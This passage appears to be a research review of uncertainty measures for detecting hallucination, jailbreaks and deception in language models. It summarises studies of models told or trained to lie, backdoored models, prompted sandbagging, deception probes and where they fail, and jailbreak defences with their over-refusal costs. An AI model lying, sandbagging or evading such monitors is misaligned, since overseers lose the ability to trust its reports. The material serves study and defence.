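A hallucination rate of 50% means that a model answered wrongly on half of the questions it didn't get right, not on half of all questions. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and its hallucination rate together imply that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right and only about 5% wrong. A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% right and a net score of 67,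 which means it must have guessed wrongly on more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

The hallucination rate counts what a model does, not the probability it assigns to its answers. A model can guess while giving its chosen answer a probability of only 20%, and semantic entropy could detect such a guess. The 59% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore shows that the model often answers when it should admit ignorance, but not that its errors were confident in Simhi and colleagues' sense. A reader who sees only the answer may have no way to tell when this happens.

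### Stated confidence under attack

Someone without access to the probabilities can ask the model how confident it is. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how easily an attacker can manipulate this stated confidence. They altered the question, the standing instructions, or the worked example that shows the model how to report its confidence. Most changes were typing errors, synonyms, and swapped or missing words. Each attack searched for changes that lowered the stated confidence while keeping the meaning roughly the same.

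The main tests used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 on medical questions, questions about common misconceptions, and yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning. Average confidence fell by up to 30 percentage points, but usually by much less. When the attack made random word changes to the questions, confidence fell by an average of 7.6 points, but 42% of the originally correct answers changed.

In the most extreme cases, all the originally correct answers changed. But in one of those cases, the published percentages imply that Llama 3 8B had originally answered only seven of the 200 questions correctly.

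The medical questions show the danger to users more clearly. When Llama 3 8B reasoned step by step, its average stated confidence was 89%, which was far too high even before the attack, since the percentages imply that it got only 51 of 200 questions right. The attack's random word changes altered 44 of those 51 answers, but average confidence over all the questions fell only to 81%, which would give users little warning.

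Obadinma and Zhu also tested altered text from an existing dataset that was not designed to affect confidence. Stated confidence fell by at most 5%, which they count as a sign of robustness. But such alterations reduce accuracy, so confidence that barely changes misleads anyone relying on it.

Common defences were largely ineffective, and some were counterproductive. But the attacks all tried to lower confidence, which would tend to make a user more careful. An attacker who wanted a user to trust a false answer would try to raise confidence, and these experiments don't show how easy that would be.

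### Would better calibration help?

One reply to all this is that the models are badly calibrated, and that better training could fix them. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p should be right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Calibration would help with false answers. If a calibrated model gave a million answers with 99% confidence, about 10,000 would be wrong, which is far better than the medical results above. But calibration alone doesn't make confidence informative. A model that gets 70% of questions right and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A model that is calibrated on ordinary questions may also stop being calibrated when someone deliberately rewords them.

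Calibration does not help with answers that are both correct and dangerous, because its formula does not account for how an answer might be used. If a calibrated model is 95% confident in each of 100 answers about making a weapon, about 95 will be right. Better calibration could even make the model more useful to an attacker, who would know which answers to check.

Better calibration would also do little about a model that has lost its refusals. Such a model could be perfectly calibrated and still answer every dangerous question. Training it to express doubt about those questions would lower its confidence but also make it less calibrated, because it would be expressing doubt about answers it gets right.

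Even when an answer is false, calibration counts a wrong date for a battle and a wrong drug dose as equal errors. An operator could require more confidence for medical questions than for history questions, but would then need something other than uncertainty to identify the requests where a mistake could do harm.

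## Uncertainty and deception

Here, a statement is deceptive if the model's internal states or other answers indicate that it takes the statement to be false. For example, a model might give the right drug dose when asked neutrally but a wrong one when the prompt gives it a reason to mislead. A false statement without such evidence is an honest error, as when a model confidently states a wrong dose because it learned the wrong one.

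*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) infers what a model believes from its other answers. It asks about a claim under a neutral prompt, repeats the question three times and adds two questions about related details. If the answers all agree, they count as the model's belief, and contradicting them under pressure counts as lying. If they disagree, nothing the model then says about the claim counts as a lie.

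A lie isn't necessarily dangerous, either. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and lying replies that includes cases where a user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing the answer to their question. A perfect lie detector would flag those replies, although many developers would prefer them to truthful answers.

### What semantic entropy leaves out

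Semantic entropy is designed to detect arbitrary errors, not consistent ones. In their *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues also set aside cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. In their blog post about the method, they list "deliberate" deception among the things it won't detect.

If a model repeats the same lie in every sample, its uncertainty score is zero, as it would be for any other repeated answer. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic".

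Liu found that semantic entropy performed close to chance at detecting the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar AUROC of 0.58 with five answers per question. Probes on the model's activations did much better, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92, although the errors were honest mistakes rather than lies.

### Why lying might change uncertainty

Uncertainty could rise when a model lies, because the false answer competes with the true one and because a question usually has more false answers than true ones. If a model asked for Australia's capital normally gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and one other city the rest, the entropy is 0.29 bits. If an instruction to lie makes it choose evenly among four other cities, the entropy rises to 2 bits.

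In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B to lie about the capital of Australia and used the logit lens to read predictions from its intermediate layers. At the question mark, late layers predicted "Canberra" with an entropy of about 2. A few tokens later, among the fixed markers that the chat format puts before a reply, the prediction was spread over Sydney, Perth and New York, with an entropy of about 6. The model then answered "Melbourne". This is only one prompt, and the higher entropy was in the intermediate layers, not in the reply.

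The argument is weaker for yes-or-no questions, which have only one false answer. A model that reliably inverts its answers could move from 95% "yes" to 95% "no" with its entropy unchanged at 0.29 bits. Deceptive answers can also follow a simple pattern. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) studied sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. When told to sandbag on multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B mostly picked options by their position, choosing E or F 58% of the time. The normalised entropy of the positions it chose fell from 0.977 to 0.793. This entropy was measured across a whole test rather than within one answer, but the drop shows that a deceptive policy can be more predictable than an honest one.

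### Token probabilities in lying models

Direct evidence on entropy and deception is limited, and most of it comes from one study. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash. In one part, the models answered 100 two-option ethical dilemmas under instructions to answer correctly, to state a false answer plainly, or to make a false answer sound honest. The researchers recorded the entropy of each prediction and the probability of each chosen token, then averaged both over the response.

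| Model | Instruction | Entropy (nats) | Token probability, whole response | Token probability, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Correct answer | 1.11 | 0.631 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-32B | Plain falsehood | 0.98 | 0.670 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-32B | Honest-sounding falsehood | 1.05 | 0.648 | 0.789 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Correct answer | 0.76 | 0.736 | 0.975 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Plain falsehood | 0.92 | 0.689 | 0.967 |
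| gpt-oss-20b | Honest-sounding falsehood | 0.99 | 0.668 | 0.970 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Correct answer | 0.82 | 0.672 | 0.942 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Plain falsehood | 0.86 | 0.656 | 0.946 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Honest-sounding falsehood | 0.90 | 0.647 | 0.940 |

When the models were asked to lie, entropy rose on gpt-oss, rose slightly on GLM, and fell on Qwen. The differences between models were as large as the effect of lying, since Qwen had higher entropy when answering correctly than gpt-oss had when asked to lie.

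The result also depends on which part of the response is scored. The whole response includes the model's reasoning, which can be hundreds of tokens long, and most of the rise on gpt-oss seems to come from there. Its final answers were almost as predictable as before. Qwen showed the reverse, with a more predictable response overall and a less predictable final answer. (For Qwen and GLM, the final-answer figures cover only the 58% to 94% of responses in which the researchers could locate the answer.)

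The task is also artificial. A "false" answer was usually the less ethical of two options, not a claim that contradicts a known fact. Asking for a correct answer in a persuasive style changed entropy by at most 0.051 nats, so persuasive writing alone doesn't explain the larger changes. But the study didn't include a comparison with an honest task as unusual as defending a wrong answer. Responses to the falsehood instructions were also longer, and the extra reasoning could have changed the average entropy.

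Asad and colleagues then looked for deception in models that had not been explicitly told to give false answers. They used scenarios from DeceptionBench, which puts models in situations with conflicting motives, and questions from MASK. GPT-5-Nano labeled each response as deceptive or not, based on the model's reasoning and answer. The table compares detecting deception by low token probability with asking the model, in the same response, how likely its answer is to be correct.

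| Model and dataset | AUROC, low token probability | AUROC, low stated belief |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.603 | 0.884 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.608 | 0.864 |
| gpt-oss, DeceptionBench | 0.754 | 0.600 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.522 | 0.716 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.737 | 0.825 |

Token probability was a weak signal of deception, close to chance for GLM on DeceptionBench. It beat stated belief only on gpt-oss, where there were just 33 deceptive responses.

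These scenarios also only loosely fit the description "without an instruction to lie". In one, the model plays a seller of counterfeit fashion, and the user asks how it will make customers believe the product is authentic. The system prompt doesn't request a falsehood, but the user's message more or less does. Qwen answered with a sales strategy and rated it "almost certainly incorrect". Since a strategy isn't a factual claim, the rating may reflect disapproval more than disbelief.

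Low token probability was much better at detecting false answers from models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. These models had learned to answer yes-or-no reading questions wrongly whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name or an informal greeting. The prompts contained no instruction to lie. In five of six combinations of model and trigger, token probability separated false answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.98. In the sixth, a version of Qwen2.5-72B triggered by female names, the AUROC was 0.45.

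However, these false answers were probably not lies. The models' stated belief in them averaged between 0.45 and 0.87, and GPT-5-Nano classified only 11% to 25% of them as deceptive. Uncertainty therefore gave its best results on the answers that were least clearly deceptive.

Training can also shift a model's baseline entropy. Fine-tuning Qwen on nearly 22,000 scenarios with the unethical option as the target lowered its entropy under nearly every instruction, including the one asking for a correct answer. A threshold set on the original model would therefore not carry over to the fine-tuned one.

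### Whether a model keeps its story straight

Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, measured how consistently models deceive across a conversation. They told five models to deceive the user on 600 trivia, translation and arithmetic questions and to keep up the deception. An answer counted as deceptive if it was wrong and the same model answered correctly without the instruction. After an unrelated task, they asked a follow-up question to see whether the model would maintain the lie.

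Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B gave deceptive first answers 80% to 99% of the time, but deceived again in only 7% to 8% of follow-ups. Comparing each model's first and follow-up answers would expose most of these lies. The other models' lies were harder to detect. With the instruction in the system prompt, o1 deceived on 71% of first questions and 91% of follow-ups, and about three quarters of those second lies were consistent with the first. For GPT-4o, up to 88% of second lies were consistent with the first.

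All these lies were told on instruction by models that are now old. The test also differs from semantic entropy, which is measured by sampling several answers to the same prompt instead of continuing the conversation. A model told to lie might name a different wrong capital in each sample, which would make semantic entropy high even though the model could easily give the right answer.

### Asking unrelated questions

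An early lie detector used token probabilities in a less direct way. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, asked the model a fixed set of yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie. The questions had nothing to do with the lie, and the idea was that a model answers them differently after lying. For each question i, the detector records

$$x_i = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

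and a logistic classifier learns which pattern of values tends to follow a lie. Unlike entropy, these values keep the direction of the answer. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1 has x = 2.2, and one with the probabilities reversed has x = −2.2, but the entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report in *Did you lie?* that the original detector had an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal. They rebuilt it with 50 follow-up questions and trained a separate version for each model. They tested it on trivia questions, using 64 system prompts that induce honesty and 64 that induce lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to maintain the lie if challenged.

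The detector's median balanced accuracy across models was 0.81. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, and guessing gives 0.5. The detector therefore worked fairly well on new prompts and questions, as long as a prompt induced the lie.

Lie detection with follow-up questions did not transfer to lies that came from training. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. One assumed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. Another underperformed on mathematics questions in English. The prompts did not tell the models to lie, and the researchers kept only replies where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. These replies are therefore better examples of deception than those of most earlier trained models, which may only have learned to produce false sentences.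 On these lies, the follow-up questions had a median balanced accuracy of 0.50, which is chance level.

The detector was also near chance when system prompts made ordinary models give the same denials about gender, so training wasn't the only cause of the failure. It seems to detect some styles of lying but not others.

### Probes for deception

A deception probe learns from examples of honest and deceptive replies. It takes the hidden state h at each of the reply's T tokens, multiplies it by learned weights w, and averages the results:

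$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(w \cdot h_t + b\right)$$

The constant b shifts the scores, and a high score indicates deception. The probe can use anything a weighted sum can extract from several thousand numbers, including signs of an instruction to mislead or of a conflict with a stored fact. Entropy is a single number that measures only how spread out the final prediction is, so it can't distinguish an honest reply from a deceptive one whose words are equally predictable.

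There is causal evidence that lying involves some specialised processing that a probe might detect. Huan and colleagues disabled 12 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on questions that it normally answered correctly but would lie about when instructed. With those heads disabled, its rate of false answers when told to lie fell to its ordinary error rate.

The best-known deception probes come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the Apollo researchers trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on very different situations, including a model concealing insider trading and a model sandbagging a safety evaluation. Huan and colleagues give the published results as AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, with the probes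 catching 95% to 99% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. They also list the main worry, that a probe may learn to recognise text about deception instead of deception itself.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled over all the harmless replies, instead of from each reply's average score. Correcting the threshold lowered detection in the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. If 10 in 10,000 replies were deceptive, a probe with the lower detection rate and a false positive rate of 1% would catch about seven of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

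The same researchers compared a probe of this design with a new one that reads the activations after the question "did you lie in the last message?" They set the thresholds of both probes and the unrelated-questions detector to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. The prompted results below are for the two Qwen models they later fine-tuned to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies, Qwen 3.5 27B | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies, Qwen 3.6 27B | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
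|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Probe, Apollo design | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe, "did you lie?" | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The Apollo design still ranked many trained lies above honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.75. Its balanced accuracy was near chance because the threshold no longer fell between the two groups. An operator with labelled examples from the new model could choose a better threshold, but one who suspects hidden deception is unlikely to have such examples.

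A language model that read the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours that model, because the researchers had already discarded replies whose reasoning didn't reveal the belief. Test data in this field can also be mislabelled. When Cooney and colleagues ran an automated check on one part of Liars' Bench, it contradicted the supposedly correct answer for 34% of the replies labelled as lies.

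The relevant information may not be detectable in a model's activations. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), features that an automatic method had labelled as related to deception failed to flag strategic lies in a game. Asad and colleagues trained probes on activations from Qwen and gpt-oss, recorded while each model judged whether a finished response was deceptive. The probes ranked deceptive responses above honest ones 92% to 96% of the time (AUROC 0.92 to 0.96). On activations recorded while the models were writing, they did so only 66% to 69% of the time, no better than many randomly chosen directions. A model may be able to recognise a deceptive response even if that recognition isn't detectable while it is writing one.

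### A proposed signature of conflict

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, looks for a lie's conflict with the known answer, without training a probe. The method puts the hidden states of all the tokens into a matrix and measures how much of it lies outside its eight strongest directions. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the matrix's singular values, which give the strength of each direction, the score is

$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

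Nyoma trained GPT-2 to give correct answers by default and wrong ones after a trigger word, and trained a second copy to give only the wrong answers, so that it had no honest training to conflict with them. On the smaller GPT-2, triggered lies scored 0.165, compared with 0.076 for correct answers and 0.077 for the second copy's wrong answers. In three newer models with up to 7 billion parameters, role-play lies also scored higher than honest answers on every fact tested (18 to 40 per model).

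Prompt length could be a much simpler explanation than conflict. Only the lying prompts in the GPT-2 test contained the trigger, and in a short prompt a few extra tokens can noticeably increase how much of the hidden states falls outside the first eight directions. That would also explain why the other two conditions scored the same. Nyoma tested for length on one newer model by padding the honest prompts, and the lies still scored higher. But the padding was the word "Note:" repeated, which probably adds less variety to the hidden states than a role-play instruction does. A better control would pad the honest prompts with an equally varied story that asks for the truth.

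Nyoma also tried to obtain lies through social pressure instead of a role-play instruction. Qwen gave a false answer about only one of 27 facts it could state correctly. Lies that nobody asked for are evidently hard to collect, at least from small models on simple questions, so nearly all the measurements above come from models that researchers had told or trained to lie.

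## Defences that act on uncertainty, and what they cost

Most of the studies so far measured uncertainty and checked whether it rose or fell when a request was dangerous. Reply length, odd wording or stock refusals can produce such a correlation. Defences that act on uncertainty allow a stronger test, because researchers can reverse or remove the uncertainty term and see whether the defence still works.

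### Rewarding predictable replies

*Safety Instincts* uses the predictability of refusals as a training signal. On 1,000 jailbreak attempts against four Llama and Qwen chat models, average token entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.91 for safe replies and from 1.02 to 1.41 for harmful ones. The two groups still overlapped a good deal. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the gap between two distributions, was between 0.303 and 0.569, so even the best possible threshold would have a balanced accuracy of only 65% to 78%. The comparison also did not include answers to harmless requests, which may be as unpredictable as harmful answers.

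The method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL), has the model write four replies to each prompt. A reply's reward is its average token entropy with the sign reversed, and training compares that reward with those of the other three:

$$r_i = -\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} H_{i,t}, \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here T is the number of tokens in reply i and H is the token entropy at each step. Training makes replies with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If two of the four replies are predictable refusals and two are less predictable harmful answers, training makes the refusals more likely, although nothing in the formula identifies them as refusals.

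The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training. The final models had trained for 30 steps of 512 prompts, about 15,000 in all, without labels or example answers. But choosing a safety dataset is a kind of labelling. The reward doesn't measure whether a prompt deserves a refusal, so the method relies on most of the prompts deserving one.

On average, the models resisted 82.8% to 95.6% of attacks before SIRL and 98.7% to 100% after it. Direct preference optimization, which needs labels, unlike SIRL, reached 96.0% to 98.2%. These attacks used prompts prepared in advance on one Llama model. *Safety Instincts* also claims in its abstract a defence rate of at least 89% against attacks that adapt to the trained model, but it reports only 71% to 89% for the Qwen models against one automated search.

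The ablation is unusually informative, because the researchers also trained models with other rewards. The table shows the share of attacks resisted.

| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Low entropy (SIRL) | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Low perplexity | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| Random | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| High entropy | 72.1% | 76.3% |

Random rewards did almost nothing, and reversing the reward made both models less safe. Rewarding predictability therefore caused the improvement, at least on these models. Rewarding low perplexity worked nearly as well as rewarding low entropy, so the improvement doesn't depend on using entropy. The researchers didn't try rewarding refusals directly, for example by searching for refusal phrases, so we can't tell from the ablation whether rewarding confidence does anything more than make refusals more common.

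Other abilities changed little. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the four models' scores moved by between −0.8 and +2.2 points. Training had to stop early to achieve this, because longer training made the models more cautious, and they occasionally refused harmless questions. Weakening the penalty for drift raised the share of attacks resisted to 99.7% but lowered scores by 5.6 points on a reasoning benchmark and 3.7 on a coding one. None of the benchmarks consisted of hard benign prompts, where unnecessary refusals would be most likely.

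SIRL should backfire on a model that complies confidently, because it strengthens whichever replies are most predictable. If all four replies in a group are harmful, SIRL still rewards the most predictable of them. After harmful fine-tuning, the models in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* began only 3% to 7% of their replies with a refusal. If that probability were the same for every request, 75% to 89% of groups of four would contain no refusal to reward. Vicuna would be another good test, since its answers to some jailbreaks were more predictable than its harmless answers. All four models in *Safety Instincts* already resisted most attacks, so the study shows only that SIRL can strengthen refusals a model already gives.

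Training on entropy also makes entropy less useful for monitoring. The entropy of the models' replies fell quickly during SIRL, so a detector would need a new threshold, and the few harmful answers that remained might have low entropy.

### Low uncertainty as the danger sign

Yang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LightDefense*, use uncertainty in the opposite direction. They make several slightly altered versions of a prompt, for instance by paraphrasing it or adding dummy tokens, and collect the model's reply to each. The uncertainty score is one minus the average similarity between replies, so a prompt that always gets the same reply scores zero. More harmful prompts tended to have lower uncertainty scores, with a correlation of −0.86. The harmfulness ratings came from Google's Perspective API, a tool for rating toxic language.

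This doesn't necessarily contradict *Safety Instincts*, because a model could vary the wording of a harmful answer unpredictably while giving much the same answer each time. The result may also reflect the choice of harmless prompts. In one example, a request for a guide to creating fake news, followed by an attack string, scored 0.32, and a request for a guide to creating news scored 0.76. The second request has many good answers. A harmless question with one short answer, such as the capital of France, should score low too.

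LightDefense makes a refusal more likely by changing the probabilities of the first three tokens in the reply. It adds to each token's probability the difference between how common that token is in refusals and in harmful answers, multiplied by a strength α. That strength depends on the uncertainty score U:

$$\alpha = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } U > 0.6 \\ 4e^{\,0.6-U} & \text{if } U \le 0.6 \end{cases}$$

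When U falls below 0.6, the strength jumps from 0 to 4 and can then rise only to about 7.3, so uncertainty mostly switches the defence on or off.

Yang and colleagues tested a version with fixed strength on Vicuna, using the harmful and harmless prompts in XSTest.

| Version | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92% | 97.8% |
| Fixed strength | 2% | 62.2% |
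| Strength set by uncertainty | 4% | 96.2% |

The uncertainty term improves helpfulness here. The fixed defence blocks slightly more harmful prompts but refuses far more harmless ones. Switching the fixed defence on for a random 4.5% of prompts would also leave 96.2% of harmless prompts answered, but the model would then answer about 88% of the harmful ones. Yang and colleagues didn't test any other switch, so it is unknown whether uncertainty is better than a guard model for deciding when to turn the defence on.

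The success rates may be unreliable because Yang and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and LightDefense pushes the reply towards such phrases. In one of their examples, the model declined and then offered help anyway. They also put the added time at 1%, but they measured the time per generated token. That figure doesn't seem to include the extra replies needed to calculate the uncertainty score, which would add far more than 1%.

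### Comparing a prompt with a harmless counterpart

A defence can account for a prompt's length and style by comparing the prompt with harmless text of the same form. In *MirrorShield* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned model writes "mirrors", sentences that match the prompt's length and grammar but have no negative sentiment. GPT-4o rejects any that fail these conditions. A mirror doesn't keep the prompt's meaning, so the mirror of a request about weapons could be about baking.

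Like TERM, MirrorShield measures attention entropy. If H is the attention entropy, p the prompt, and m₁ and m₂ two of its mirrors, the score is

$$\text{RIU} = \frac{|H(m_1)-H(m_2)|}{|H(p)-H(m_1)|}$$

If the mirrors differ from each other by 0.1 and the prompt differs from the first mirror by 0.1, the score is 1. If the prompt differs by 0.4, the score is 0.25. When the score falls below a threshold, MirrorShield simplifies the prompt and asks the model questions about it, repeating this until the score is high enough.

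Average attack success fell from 73.4% to 3.6% on Vicuna and from 31.5% to 0.6% on Llama 2. The score classified 97% of 200 prompts correctly at the best threshold, but the researchers found that threshold using the same 200 prompts.

No ablation removed or replaced the entropy score. When the mirrors no longer had to match the prompt's length, every attack succeeded exactly as often as with no defence, because the calculation compares texts token by token. Dropping the sentiment condition, the only one meant to keep the mirrors harmless, had little effect, and no attack then succeeded more than 7.1% of the time. Pu and colleagues say this is because mirrors are rarely harmful anyway. The ablations show that matching the prompt's form matters, but they provide no evidence that the score responds to harm.

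The follow-up questions may account for much of the defence's effect. One of them checks directly for harm by asking whether the prompt involves sensitive topics. Limiting the number of rounds made little difference, but the ablation seems to have kept at least one round. Asking the same questions about every prompt, without calculating entropy, would show whether the entropy score contributes anything. In an earlier version of the paper, Pu and colleagues (2025) concede that the method may miss subtle manipulation that doesn't affect attention.

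In their comparison, a perplexity filter on Llama 2 reduced the success rate of the GCG attack from 38.2% to zero but made no difference to the other nine attacks. It also lowered the model's win rate on VicunaEval, a set of harmless tasks, from 92.5% to 70.3%. With MirrorShield, the win rate was 91.2%.

### Perplexity rules in working software

Perplexity filters are nevertheless available in software that companies can use. NeMo Guardrails, a library from the chip company NVIDIA for adding safety checks to chat applications, includes two perplexity rules. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, operators have to switch them on and choose the thresholds. A tutorial, NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, computes perplexity with GPT-2 Large and sets these thresholds:

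- The first rule flags a prompt if its length divided by its perplexity exceeds 89.79.
- The second rule flags a prompt if the perplexity of its beginning or end exceeds 1,845.65.

According to NVIDIA's documentation, jailbreaks typically have higher perplexity. The second rule is consistent with this. It should catch most GCG strings, and it avoids much of the dilution that affects averages over whole prompts. But the first rule divides by perplexity, according to NVIDIA's function reference, so lower perplexity raises the score and a long, fluent prompt gets a high one.

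If length is measured in characters, a prompt with a perplexity of 20 triggers the first rule at about 1,800 characters, or roughly 300 words. A prompt with a perplexity of 447, like the earlier short request with an attack string, would need about 40,000 characters to trigger it. The first rule therefore looks suited to long role-play jailbreaks, but it would also flag a well-written report pasted in for a summary.

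NVIDIA offers a trained alternative for the same library, *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect*, a model developed to detect jailbreak attempts. NVIDIA describes it as ready for commercial use.

Rules like these can score a prompt with any open model, but measuring uncertainty in the reply requires token probabilities from the model that writes it. Operators of open-weight models have all of these probabilities. OpenAI's interface returned only the five highest in Candogan and colleagues' tests, and recent reasoning models often return none.

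Entropy can't be calculated exactly from only the top few token probabilities. Suppose the interface returns the top five, which are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 2.16 bits if a single token has the remaining 0.1, but 3.82 bits if 100,000 tokens share it equally.

### A guard model's own uncertainty

A guard model's uncertainty, unlike a chatbot's, is directly about harm. The guard model classifies a prompt, for example, as safe or unsafe, and its confidence comes from the relative probabilities of the tokens "safe" and "unsafe". A probability near one half means the model is uncertain which label applies.

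This is useful only if the confidence is informative. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. They sorted the predictions into groups B by confidence, compared each group's accuracy with its average confidence, and took the weighted average of the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

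$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

N is the total number of predictions. The lowest average ECE of any guard model was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for replies. The highest was about 28% for both tasks. Results also varied between datasets. On harmful requests from HarmBench, the original Llama Guard had an ECE of 68.1%, so it must have been confidently wrong about many of them. WildGuard, another guard model, had an ECE of 6.3% on the same requests.

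On ordinary benchmark prompts, several guard models were more than 90% confident in most of their predictions, whether right or wrong. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 34.9%. With that F1, at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. If both figures are right, most of the ECE must come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence.

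A single word could also change the confidence a lot. The original Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of being safe, but gave the word "unsafe" only 18.2%. Llama Guard 3's confidence about a reply depended partly on the prompt. It gave blank replies an average 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts, but only 16.4% after unsafe ones.

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that don't require retraining, but none worked in every case. Contextual calibration, one of the three, adjusts the probabilities according to the guard model's verdict on empty text. It lowered the average ECE on prompts from 28.5% to 25.8% for Llama Guard but raised it from 14.4% to 24.1% for WildGuard. The corrections require the guard model's raw scores, which closed moderation services may not provide.

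### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger check

A guard model's uncertainty can determine which cases get a check that uses more compute. *SafeRoute* (2025) tested a rule that runs Llama Guard 3 1B first and passes a case to the 8B version when the small model's entropy exceeds 0.5. With natural logarithms, that threshold corresponds to about 80% confidence, and less confident cases are passed on. The rule was a baseline for SafeRoute's own method, a trained router that takes the small model's internal state as input.

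Overconfidence is a serious problem for such a rule, because if the small model wrongly passes a harmful request with 95% confidence, the large model never receives it. Even at 90% confidence, the entropy is 0.33 nats, or 0.47 bits, so the case stays with the small model whichever unit the rule uses.

Temperature scaling, one of the corrections in Liu and colleagues' study, can lower the confidence of all the verdicts, but with only two labels it doesn't change how they rank by confidence. An operator who always sends the least certain 10% of cases to the large model would therefore gain nothing from it. It might help an operator who instead sends every case below a fixed confidence threshold.

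Leading laboratories also describe checking in stages, but they use classifiers trained to recognise misuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines probes on the protected model's activations with separate classifier models. On conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a probe followed by a small classifier could be more robust than the small classifier alone, using about a hundredth of the computation. The systems were set to refuse only 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

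Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the same principle, in which a first layer that uses little compute clears most cases and a model that uses more compute handles the ambiguous ones. A case is ambiguous here if a classifier is unsure whether it is misuse. A chatbot's uncertainty about its next word doesn't measure this.

### False alarms in a million requests

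The 0.1% refusal rate matters because attacks are probably rare. If a share π of requests are attacks, a filter catches a share R of them, and its false positive rate is F, then the share of its flags that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are attacks and a filter catches every one. The table uses the 8.87% average false positive rate of Jain and colleagues' windowed perplexity filter and the 25% rate built into SENTRY's threshold. The last row uses 0.1% for comparison.

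| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 249,750 | 0.4% |
| 8.87% | 88,611 | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50.0% |

If a service refused every request that the perplexity filter flagged, it would refuse about 89 harmless requests for each attack it stopped. A higher detection rate can't improve this ratio, because the example already assumes that the filter catches every attack.

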